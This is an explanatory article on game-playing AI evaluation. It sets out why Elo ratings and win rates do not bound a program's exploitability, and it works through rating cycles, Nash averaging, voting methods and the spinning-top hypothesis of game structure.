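# Why high Elo ratings and win rates against humans do not imply low exploitability

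## What ratings, win rates and exploitability measure

Developers of game-playing programs usually report strength as a win rate against people or other programs, or as an Elo rating, a single number that summarises many such results. Both measure how well a player does on average against the opponents it met. Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is how much a player stands to lose against the opponent best suited to beat it. A program can top a rating list and still be as exploitable as the rules of the game allow. Developers who call a program superhuman mean that on average it beats the best human players in ordinary play, but it could still lose badly to an opponent suited to beating it.

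### Strategies, the value of a game and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player wins the other loses, as in chess, Go and two-player poker. A strategy, often called a "policy" in machine learning, is a rule for what to do in every situation that can arise in the game, and it may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, "always throw paper" is a strategy, and so is "throw each of the three with probability one third". A trained program whose settings no longer change is also a strategy.

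A best response is a strategy that does best against a given fixed strategy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one side's strategy turns the game into a single-player problem, because the opponent becomes part of the environment. In rock-paper-scissors this problem is trivial, because the best response to "always paper" is "always scissors".

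Now suppose that a player has to reveal her strategy in advance and that her opponent then picks a best response. The prudent choice is the strategy whose worst result is least bad, and the expected result it secures is the value of the game. In two-player zero-sum games it makes no difference which side has to reveal first:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v$$

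Here $u_1$ is the first player's expected payoff when the two sides use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The two payoffs therefore sum to one instead of zero, which changes only the constants in the formulas. The value is 0.5 for rock-paper-scissors and for any other game in which the players hold identical positions or swap sides equally often.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee each player the value of the game. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, a player who uses such a strategy does not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does, provided that neither side has a built-in advantage or that the players alternate sides. *Student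 of Games*, a 2021 paper on a program for several board and card games, calls this "perfect defence". It also notes that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so if two players independently compute different equilibria, the strategies they play against each other still form an equilibrium.

The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so a player who has it can still lose individual games. A beginner who throws at random will win, on average, a third of her games against a perfect rock-paper-scissors player.

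Most strong programs are trained by self-play, in which an agent plays against itself or its earlier versions. Brown and Sandholm write that Pluribus begins by playing at random and improves as it learns which actions, and which mixtures of actions, do better against earlier versions of its strategy. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for board games, a neural network proposes moves and a search through possible continuations improves on them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that the network with search is stronger than the network alone, so the network can learn from games the stronger version plays against itself.

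Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but that self-play may fail to converge in games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors. The proof does not carry over to a large program trained for a finite time. The same researchers trained weak Go programs that reliably beat a superhuman one.

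### Elo as an average over opponents

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) lists Go, sports, video games and the comparison of language models among its later uses. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score of a game between them. If A has the rating $R_A$ and B the rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

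$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After each game, A's rating changes by a constant times the difference between A's actual score and $E_A$, so a player who keeps doing better than predicted keeps rising.

Ratings are relative. Jones notes that adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a rating such as 2,800 has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of fixed agents varied significantly when the researchers changed which other agents took part.

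A raw win rate depends on the pool even more directly, since it makes no allowance for how strong the opponents were. Ignoring that correction, both measures rest on the same kind of quantity. If opponent $\sigma_j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the population, the player's average score is

$$\sum_j w_j\,u(\pi,\sigma_j)$$

An opponent with a small share hardly affects the sum, and an opponent outside the population does not affect it at all. (One number per player also leaves no way to represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which Jones calls the system's central limitation.)

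### Exploitability as a worst case

Exploitability replaces the weighted sum with a maximum. Wang and colleagues define it as the expected payoff that a best response achieves above the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's payoff. The maximum is over every strategy the rules permit, however common or rare, including strategies that no person or program has ever played. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ secures the value, that is, when $\pi$ is an equilibrium strategy.

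A small example separates the two measures completely. Take a population that plays rock 80% of the time, paper 15% and scissors 5%, and treat it as a single opponent with a rating of its own. "Always paper" wins against rock, draws against paper and loses to scissors, so its average score is

0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.875

Odds of 7 to 1 correspond to an Elo rating 400 × log₁₀ 7, or about 338 points, above the population. Yet "always scissors" beats "always paper" in every game. The best response therefore scores 1, and since the value of the game is 0.5, the exploitability is 0.5, the largest possible on this scale.

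| Strategy | Average score against the population | Elo relative to the population | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.875 | +338 | Always scissors | 0.5 |
| Always rock | 0.45 | −35 | Always paper | 0.5 |
| Always scissors | 0.175 | −269 | Always rock | 0.5 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | Any strategy | 0 |

The ratings of the three fixed throws span about 607 points, but all three are equally exploitable. Uniform random play scores 0.5 against this and every other population, so it gains no points, yet it is the only strategy in the table that no opponent can beat in the long run.

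If the population swaps its rock and scissors frequencies, the rating of "always paper" falls from 338 points above the population to 338 points below, while its exploitability stays at 0.5. A player who throws paper with probability $p$ and otherwise plays uniformly scores 0.5 + 0.375$p$ against the original population and has an exploitability of 0.5$p$. Increasing $p$ therefore raises both the player's rating against that population and its exploitability.

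Papers scale exploitability differently, so published figures need some care. A research program usually has a strategy for each of the two seats, and papers differ in how they combine the two results. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) keeps a separate figure for each player. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the two figures and calls the sum exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" only for the average over players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) does the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures exploitability by the best response's win rate.

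If both players always play paper, their exploitability is 0.5 when averaged over the players and 1 when summed. With the other common scoring, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, these values double to 1 and 2. For this reason, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) converted earlier poker results to a common scale before comparing them.

### How much an average reveals about the worst case

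A player's average score gives a useful lower bound on its exploitability only when that average is below the game's value. If a player averages a score $s$ against some population, its opponents average 1 − $s$, and the best of them must do at least that well. In a game with value 0.5, the player's exploitability is therefore at least 0.5 − $s$. A player who averages 0.3 has an exploitability of at least 0.2. For a player who averages 0.875, the bound is negative and rules out nothing.

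A high average score also doesn't limit how badly a player can do against one particular opponent, unless the average is extremely high. An opponent that makes up a share $w$ of the population can lower the average by at most $w$, even if it wins every game. In the example, "always scissors" has a share of 5%, so only an average above 0.95 would rule out losing every game to it. A tester can include all three fixed throws in rock-paper-scissors, but Wang and colleagues put the number of possible states in Go at about 10^172, and no test population covers more than a tiny fraction of the strategies such a game allows.

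Results from a real competition show how average performance and exploitability can differ. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 43 programs from two tournaments that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. A match lasted 1,000 throws. Because the programs could use the history of the match, most tried to predict the opponent while staying unpredictable themselves. For each program, the paper reports the average return, meaning wins minus losses per match against a randomly chosen member of the population, and the largest margin by which any single member beat it.

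| Player | Average return | Largest loss to any of the 43 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | 288 | 4 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model with no training in the game | 201 | 46 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Phasenbott has a much higher average return than Shofar, but its largest loss is also much larger. Greenberg has the highest average return of all and loses almost nothing to any opponent in the population, so an agent can do well on both measures. But a high average return is no evidence that an agent's largest loss is small.

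The same pattern appears within one of the study's learning methods. When it could use only the previous round, it earned 178 per match and lost at most 91. When it could use the previous two, it earned slightly less, 171, and its largest loss rose to 155.

The right-hand column is noisy and gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Uniform random play has a true exploitability of zero, and its score of 9 comes largely from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, so differences of a few points mean little. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the average loss rose from 316 to 420. An opponent that nobody has written yet may win by even more.

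Some highly rated agents in larger games are closer to "always paper". *VGC-Bench* (2025) introduces a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, a two-player battle game with hidden information. The paper took the agent with the highest Elo rating in each of four settings and trained a separate opponent solely to beat it. After three million training steps, each opponent won about 100% of its games against its target. The paper's best-performing agent also won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, although strong players who faced it many times in a row learned to beat it.

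Exploitability also fails to distinguish some strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses only to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. Distinguishing them requires measuring either their average performance or how hard the winning line is to find. Lanctot and colleagues therefore want agents judged on both average performance and exploitability.

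### Why strong results do not show equilibrium play

A program that does not lose in the long run to the opponents it has faced is not necessarily playing an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, but the program's results cover only some opponents. Many strategies that are far from equilibrium, such as "always paper", also beat those opponents.

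In rock-paper-scissors, a player with a high average score, such as 0.875, must be exploitable, because the only equilibrium strategy scores exactly 0.5 against every opponent. Brown and Sandholm point out that in complex games an equilibrium strategy does win in expectation when the opponent makes mistakes, since even tying with it may be difficult. A large winning margin in poker or Go therefore doesn't show whether a player is using an equilibrium strategy.

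A program may score lower than it could against weak opponents because it chooses moves that work well against strong ones. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position in which a gamble wins immediately at least half the time. The gamble's expected score is therefore at least 50% against any opponent, and it is probably the best move against a perfect one. Against a much weaker player, a quiet endgame would probably have scored higher. Obscuro does not try to model its opponent, and according to the paper, it may do less well against weak players than a program designed to exploit them.

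Matching a perfect player's results does not show that an agent is hard to exploit either, because a perfect player is seldom the best response to an imperfect one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform random play is perfect, but on average it only draws level with "always paper", which loses every game to "always scissors". Jones trained programs for Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides, and anchored his ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. His best agents reliably drew level with MoHex over paired games with sides switched. These matches would not reveal an agent's weakness in positions that MoHex's moves never lead to.

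Consistent losses to a single opponent do show that a player's strategy is not an equilibrium strategy, provided the sides are balanced and there are enough games to rule out luck. This holds even if that opponent is weak against everyone else.

Part of the confusion comes from how developers describe their methods. Brown and Sandholm write that the superhuman programs in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate a Nash equilibrium rather than to exploit particular opponents. That was the goal of the training, and only an estimate of a finished program's exploitability can show how close it came.

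### Three or more players

The guarantee no longer holds when a game has a third player. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays one unit to each of them. Everyone playing heads is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone pays two units. Everyone playing tails is also an equilibrium. If one player follows the heads equilibrium and the other two follow the tails equilibrium, the player choosing heads loses two units every round, even though her strategy is part of an exact equilibrium.

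She can still lose on average if she randomises. If she tosses a fair coin, two opponents who both always choose heads win one unit per round on average. If the coin is biased, two opponents who make the same choice as each other can win even more. No strategy in this game guarantees a player the average payoff of zero that each would get from an even contest.

With a third player, equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable, and two opponents' combined choices can hurt a player even if neither intends it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the first problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players equally, and players who each compute one independently will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI's post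 on Pluribus concludes that with more than two players, a player can lose while playing an exact Nash equilibrium strategy.

Equilibrium strategies may still do well in such games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) reports that an exact equilibrium strategy for a three-player game with hidden information defeated a variety of realistic opponents, but no theorem extends that result to other opponents. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm abandoned equilibrium as the goal and aimed instead to build a program that consistently defeats elite human professionals, which is a standard of average performance.

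## What the Elo formula leaves out

Fitting Elo ratings to a table of results means choosing a number for each player so that the rating differences predict the actual scores as closely as possible. Ten players have 45 pairings, but only the differences between ratings matter, so the fit has nine independent numbers, too few to keep all the information in the table.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, work out what remains. If all pairings count equally, ratings stop changing on average exactly when every player's predicted total score equals its actual total:

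$$\sum_j \hat p_{ij}=\sum_j p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is player $i$'s actual average score against player $j$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the score that Elo predicts. The ratings preserve each player's total score, but not which opponents it came from. A higher rating means a higher predicted score against every opponent, so when all players meet equally often, ranking them by rating gives the same order as ranking them by total score. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always throw rock, paper and scissors respectively have equal totals and therefore equal ratings. Elo predicts a score of 0.5 between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

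### Ratings plus a cyclic remainder

The lost information is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, log-odds of 2 mean a score of about 0.88, and swapping the players flips the sign. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. With ratings expressed in these units, Elo assumes that the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ equal the rating difference $r_i-r_j$.

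Balduzzi and colleagues split any table of log-odds $A_{ij}$ into a part that has this form and a part that does not:

$$A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+\tilde A_{ij},\qquad r_i=\frac1n\sum_j A_{ij}$$

Each player's rating $r_i$ is the average of its log-odds against all $n$ players, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero. The remainder $\tilde A$ averages to zero for every player. If the remainder is zero everywhere, the ratings reproduce the whole table exactly. This happens only if the log-odds around every triangle of players sum to zero, that is, if $A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}=0$ for all $i$, $j$ and $k$.

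In an example with three players, the log-odds are 2 for A beating B, 2 for B beating C and −1 for A beating C. The players' average log-odds, counting 0 for each player against itself, are (0 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 for A, (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0 for B and (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3 for C.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Rating difference | Remainder | Actual score | Score predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
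| A against B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| B against C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| C against A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

A ranks above C, although C beats A in 73% of their games. The remainder is the same size at every step of the cycle and larger than any of the rating differences. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) divides the overall size of the remainder by that of the ratings part, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. It calls a table effectively intransitive when this ratio exceeds 1, and the ratio here is about 2.4.

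Elo's own updates would approach somewhat different ratings from these averages, because Elo matches total scores rather than average log-odds. Fitted to the same three players, Elo puts A about 70 points above C, while the averages imply a gap of 116. Both methods give the same order here, and their ratings agree whenever there is no remainder.

### Copies of a player

Since a rating depends on totals, it also depends on how many players of each kind are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues start with three players in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. Each player's average log-odds of winning is zero. They then add a second copy of C. B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to, so B's average rises to 1.15 and A's falls to −1.15. That puts B 400 Elo points ahead of A, even though B still loses 99% of their games. Fitting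 Elo to the scores gives a smaller gap, but B is still about 180 points ahead.

Copies of a player can distort Elo predictions even if the players have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A scores 0.55 against B, B scores 0.52 against C, and A scores 0.9 against C. With one B in the pool, an Elo fit predicts about 0.78 for A against C. With ten copies of B, according to the paper, the prediction drops to 0.631. Most of A's and C's games are now close ones against B, so their lopsided results against each other have little effect on the fit. Near-copies are common in machine learning, where developers often enter several versions of a program that differ only in their settings.

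### Who plays whom

The number of games between each pair also affects the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever a table has a remainder, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different long-run ratings, meaning ratings whose expected change is zero. They also show that each fixed schedule has exactly one set of these ratings, provided that it connects all the players directly or through others.

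In their argument, each player is a point, and a line connects any two who meet. If the lines form a tree, only one path connects any two players, and ratings can match every result exactly. The rating difference between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along that path. If there is a remainder, two paths between the same players can have different sums, so trees containing those paths produce different ratings.

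In this way, each of the three players above ranks first under some schedule. The table sets the lowest rating under each schedule to zero.

| Pairings played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 695 | 347 | 0 |
| A–B and C–A | 347 | 0 | 521 |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 521 | 174 |
| All three, equally often | 70 | 35 | 0 |

Every player plays the same way in every row. The first three schedules are extreme because each leaves out a pairing, but adding a few games of that pairing would change the long-run ratings only slightly, since they vary continuously with the schedule. Many platforms also choose opponents by their current ratings, so the schedule keeps changing. Hamilton and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that ratings may fail to converge under such matchmaking.

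### Errors without a cycle

Elo sometimes cannot fit a table of win rates exactly, even when the table contains no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players in a strict order. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. For some win rates that follow this pattern, Elo ranks the second player first.

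When all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by their total scores, so it can rank a player below an opponent it usually beats. Suppose the first of three players scores 0.55 against each of the others, while the second scores 0.95 against the third. The first player's total is 1.10 and the second's is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo therefore rates the second player about 77 points higher and predicts that it will score 0.61 against the first, although it actually scores 0.45. If the second player always beats the third, the first could score as much as 0.66 against each of them and still rank second.

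*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) shows that Elo recovers the right order in any such game without ties if one first compresses the winning margins. With enough compression, a narrow win counts almost as much as a large one, and the rating order approaches a ranking by how many opponents each player beats. The compressed ratings no longer predict scores directly, so one has to reverse the compression afterwards.

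### How a rating hides an exploit

These errors concern players with ordinary records, but the effect on exploitability is more extreme. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 equally rated opponents equally often and scores 0.99 against each. Its odds are 99 to 1, so its rating is about 798 points (400 × log₁₀ 99) above theirs.

Now suppose it loses every game to one of the thousand. Its average score is 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98901, and if the opponents' ratings stay fixed, it is still rated about 782 points above them. Its lead has fallen by about 2%, which is easy to mistake for noise, but its exploitability is now 0.5, the maximum in a game with value 0.5.

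The exploit hardly shows in the exploiter's own rating either. If the 1,000 opponents also play one another and break even, beating the top-rated agent every time raises the exploiter less than one point above the rest, so it would look like an average member of the pool.

The agent's rating falls substantially only when many opponents can beat it. If ten of them win every game, its lead is about 677 points, and if a hundred do, it is about 365. Its exploitability is the same in all these cases. A developer could see the agent's score of zero against these opponents in the full table of results, but a leaderboard usually publishes only the ratings.

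### More numbers per player

One response is to keep a rating but add numbers that capture the cycles. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, gives each player a rating $r$ and, in its simplest form, two coordinates $x$ and $y$. It predicts the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ as

$$r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-y_ix_j$$

The last two terms change sign when the players swap places, as a cyclic remainder must. In the worked example, placing A, B and C at the corners of a suitable equilateral triangle centered on the origin reproduces the remainder of 5/3 at each step, and therefore all three scores.

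Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for eight Go programs, Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of them formed a cycle, including one AlphaGo version that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another that used a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual score | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
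| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. Some improvement is unsurprising, since multidimensional Elo uses three numbers per player instead of one. Copies of a player can still distort it, as Lanctot and colleagues point out in their paper on voting methods.

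Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and use only two numbers per player. When the main component of a payoff table is transitive, these numbers can be read as strength and consistency, where a consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Their method puts their three players in the right order. When they hid 20% of the entries in a range of payoff tables, it predicted the missing results better on average than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer parameters. However, Vadori and Savani construct transitive games for which the transitive part of either method ranks players wrongly, and one game that Bertrand's method splits entirely into cyclic parts.

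More complex rating models do not always predict results better than Elo. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* tested how well rating systems predict the next result in real match data. Although the data did not fit Elo's assumptions, Elo and its close relatives beat a multidimensional version and a model with a separate estimate for each pair of players in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game Renju. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) also found that Elo consistently reduced ranking errors when data was limited, although a newer method did significantly better on results from Atari video games. One number per player may be the best summary of sparse results. But these tests measure accuracy over many pairings, so one disastrous pairing has little effect on their results.

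### Nash averaging and voting

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, changes how much each opponent counts. It uses the table to define a game in which two managers each choose a player, possibly at random, and each manager's payoff is the log-odds that their player beats the other's. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of players that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture.

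In the worked example, the weights are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. All three players are rated zero, so they tie, whereas Elo put A first. Every rating also stays at zero in the balanced cycle with two copies of C, where each copy gets a weight of 1/6 instead of C's original 1/3. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related equilibrium method with up to 1,000 near-copies of adversarial prompts in the data. Elo ratings became more skewed as the near-copies accumulated, while the equilibrium ratings changed only gradually.

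Nash averaging also has drawbacks. Balduzzi and colleagues give a three-player example in which a tiny change in the results lowers one player's rating from 0 to −1.5, or about 260 Elo points, because the equilibrium shifts all its weight to one player. The evaluator also doesn't control which opponents or tasks count. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human baseline tied for first because the equilibrium put its weight on the games that were hardest for the leading agents. Lanctot and colleagues object in the voting paper that this weighting can discard most of the available data, and that the ratings are highly sensitive to which agents take part.

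The paper proposes voting methods instead. Each task or match counts as a voter that ranks the agents, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a second saved in another. Some voting rules guarantee that an agent who beats each rival in a majority of comparisons comes first, which would correct the ranking of Bertrand's three players. The paper favours maximal lotteries, a rule that finds the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the voting margins. Under this rule, adding copies of an agent does not distort the ranking, and the members of a cycle are joint winners. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes another approach, α-Rank, which simulates a process that moves between strategies and rates each strategy by the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

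### Strategies that nobody entered

All these methods start from a table of results, which has no row for a strategy that nobody has entered. Bertrand's method can fill in a missing result between two players because both have records against others, so it can't do this for a strategy with no record.

If a rock-paper-scissors tournament has only two players, one that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, paper wins every game. Elo then ranks paper first, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and in a voting-based ranking every voter prefers it. The results also contain no cycle that could reveal a problem, because a cycle needs at least three players. But paper is still highly exploitable, because a player that always chose scissors would beat it every game.

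In the 1,000-opponent example, Nash averaging is much more sensitive than Elo to the single opponent who beats the agent. Suppose this opponent wins 99% of its games against the agent (a perfect record would have infinite log-odds) and the opponents break even with one another. The equilibrium puts half its weight on this opponent, spreads the other half over the remaining 999 and gives the agent none. Everyone receives a rating of zero, so the agent's lead disappears. Without that opponent, the equilibrium would put all its weight on the agent and rate the others about 798 points below it. The agent's strategy, and so its exploitability, is the same in both cases.

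Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", and recommend using a diverse set of agents. More diversity makes the table more likely to include a damaging opponent, but looking for one outside the table requires searching the game's legal strategies.

Papers on evaluation also use the word "exploitability" for games played on a table of results, which can obscure this limit. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) choose winning agents separately for each prompt or task and prove bounds on the exploitability of the mixtures they learn. In their setting, the opponent picks from a fixed list of candidate agents. A mixture with zero exploitability in this sense does not lose on average to any agent on the list, but it may still lose to an agent outside it.

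## How much cycling has been measured in real games

A strong player that loses to a weak one is usually part of a cycle. If the strong player beats most of the field, and most of the field beats the weak player, then some third player loses to the strong one and beats the weak one, which completes the cycle. Frequent cycles among a game's best players would therefore suggest that top-rated players often have serious weaknesses. An absence of cycles might be evidence against such weaknesses, but only if the researchers included opponents that could exploit them.

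### The spinning top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the games people like to play share the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrower towards both ends. Height represents a strategy's general strength, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that strength.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people stay interested in a game if practice helps them beat less experienced players and several styles of play are worth trying. The first condition requires a strong overall order of skill. The second produces cycles among players of similar skill, because an opening in chess or Go may do well against some openings and badly against others without being better overall. In their account, style matters less as players improve, so results at the highest level depend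 mostly on skill. The lowest level consists of strategies designed to lose, few of which lose to every opponent.

### Long cycles from coded moves

The wide middle is the part of the hypothesis supported by a proof. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game "n-bit communicative" if each player can send the other n bits of information through moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. They prove that, in such a game, any consistent table of wins, draws and losses between 2ⁿ players (rounded down) matches the results of some set of real strategies.

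Each strategy has a number, and the player uses early moves to spell it out in binary. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a shared table of results and cooperate to reach the listed result, with the designated loser playing to lose. The table creates a cycle that includes every strategy if each one beats all those with lower numbers, except that the last loses to the first.

In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits through their moves, enough for any win-loss table of 47 strategies. For Go, the proof divides the 19 × 19 board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre empty. Each player fills one half, and the order of their moves encodes their message. The 180! possible orders can encode about 1,094 bits, which the paper rounds down to 1,000. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or plays in the centre, depending on the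 table. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

These figures are lower bounds. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the only move ends the game, but it still has a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a small game with 161 strategies. The theorem guarantees only tables of four in that game, but they counted more than 140 cycles.

The theorem shows that the rules of Go allow almost any pattern of results between strategies. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a set of 47 strategies can include one that beats 45 of the others and loses only to a strategy that all the rest beat. But the theorem relies on strategies that, in Go, fill half the board in a coded order and then resign on cue. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way and that such strategies would be very weak against ordinary opponents. The theorem therefore leaves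 open whether cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies.

The paper calculates the guaranteed cycle length in tic-tac-toe when players must choose their moves by searching a certain number of moves ahead. This length falls quickly as the search gets deeper. That suggests there is less cycling with deeper search, but does not prove it, because actual cycles can be much longer than the guaranteed ones.

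### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues introduce Nash clustering to measure the shape in a table of results. The method finds the equilibrium mixture of the two managers' game from Nash averaging and puts every player with a positive weight into the first cluster. It then removes those players and repeats the process to form the next cluster, until no players remain. A cluster's place in the sequence indicates strength, and its size measures cycling.

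Suppose a champion beats four other players. Three of them, A, B and C, form a cycle, and all three beat the fourth, a novice. A manager who can choose anyone always picks the champion, so the champion forms the first cluster alone. With the champion removed, the equilibrium is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each, so they form the second cluster. The novice forms the last. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle like a spinning top.

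Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a manager who picks players from an earlier cluster can at least break even against one who picks from a later cluster. The result applies to whole clusters, so an individual player from the earlier cluster may still lose to someone in the later one.

The size of a cluster can also overstate the amount of cycling. Like Nash averaging, the method selects the most evenly spread equilibrium, so players who draw all their games with one another can form a large cluster without any cycle. According to the paper, this choice may make the top look wider than necessary. Counting three-player cycles measures cycling more directly, and a computer can do it quickly even for a large table, though longer cycles are much harder to count.

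### Results from sampled agents

Czarnecki and colleagues applied Nash clustering to nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3 × 3 Hex, Go and the wall-building game Quoridor (each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards), and StarCraft II.

For the eight board games, the researchers generated 2,000 agents using two standard search methods. They varied strength by changing how far ahead the agents looked or how many continuations they simulated, and varied behaviour by using 50 random seeds per setting. They designed some agents to try to lose. Each pair of agents played twice, with each agent going first once. After the researchers removed agents with identical results, an average of about 1,000 remained per game.

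All nine games showed the predicted shape. In 3 × 3 Go, for example, the clusters were largest at medium strength and got smaller towards the weakest and strongest levels, although the strongest clusters still contained more than one agent.

Some games invented to study game theory looked different. In Blotto, two players each distribute a fixed number of units over several fields and try to outnumber each other on as many fields as possible. With ten units and five fields, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger, because good play requires mixing many allocations unpredictably. In the Disc game, each strategy is a point in a circle and the payoff consists only of the cyclic term from multidimensional Elo, so no strategy is better overall than another. Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, seemed to behave like Blotto, so the hypothesis may not apply to games with hidden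 information in which players have to bluff.

The StarCraft II results come from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. None of these agents tried to lose, but the early ones lost to nearly every other agent because later agents had trained to beat them, and this created the narrow bottom of the shape. Cycles appeared once DeepMind added agents trained to exploit the others. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the data describe the games AlphaStar's training produced rather than StarCraft II itself, and that more even sampling would probably show only the upper half of the shape.

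Random tables can also produce a spinning top. The paper builds one by giving each player a random strength and adding a random adjustment to each pairing. Most players are of middling strength, so the adjustments have the most opportunities to form cycles there. The shape can thus come from the distribution of players in the table as well as from the game's rules. Czarnecki and colleagues tried to cover all levels of strength in the board games, but they acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee uniform sampling.

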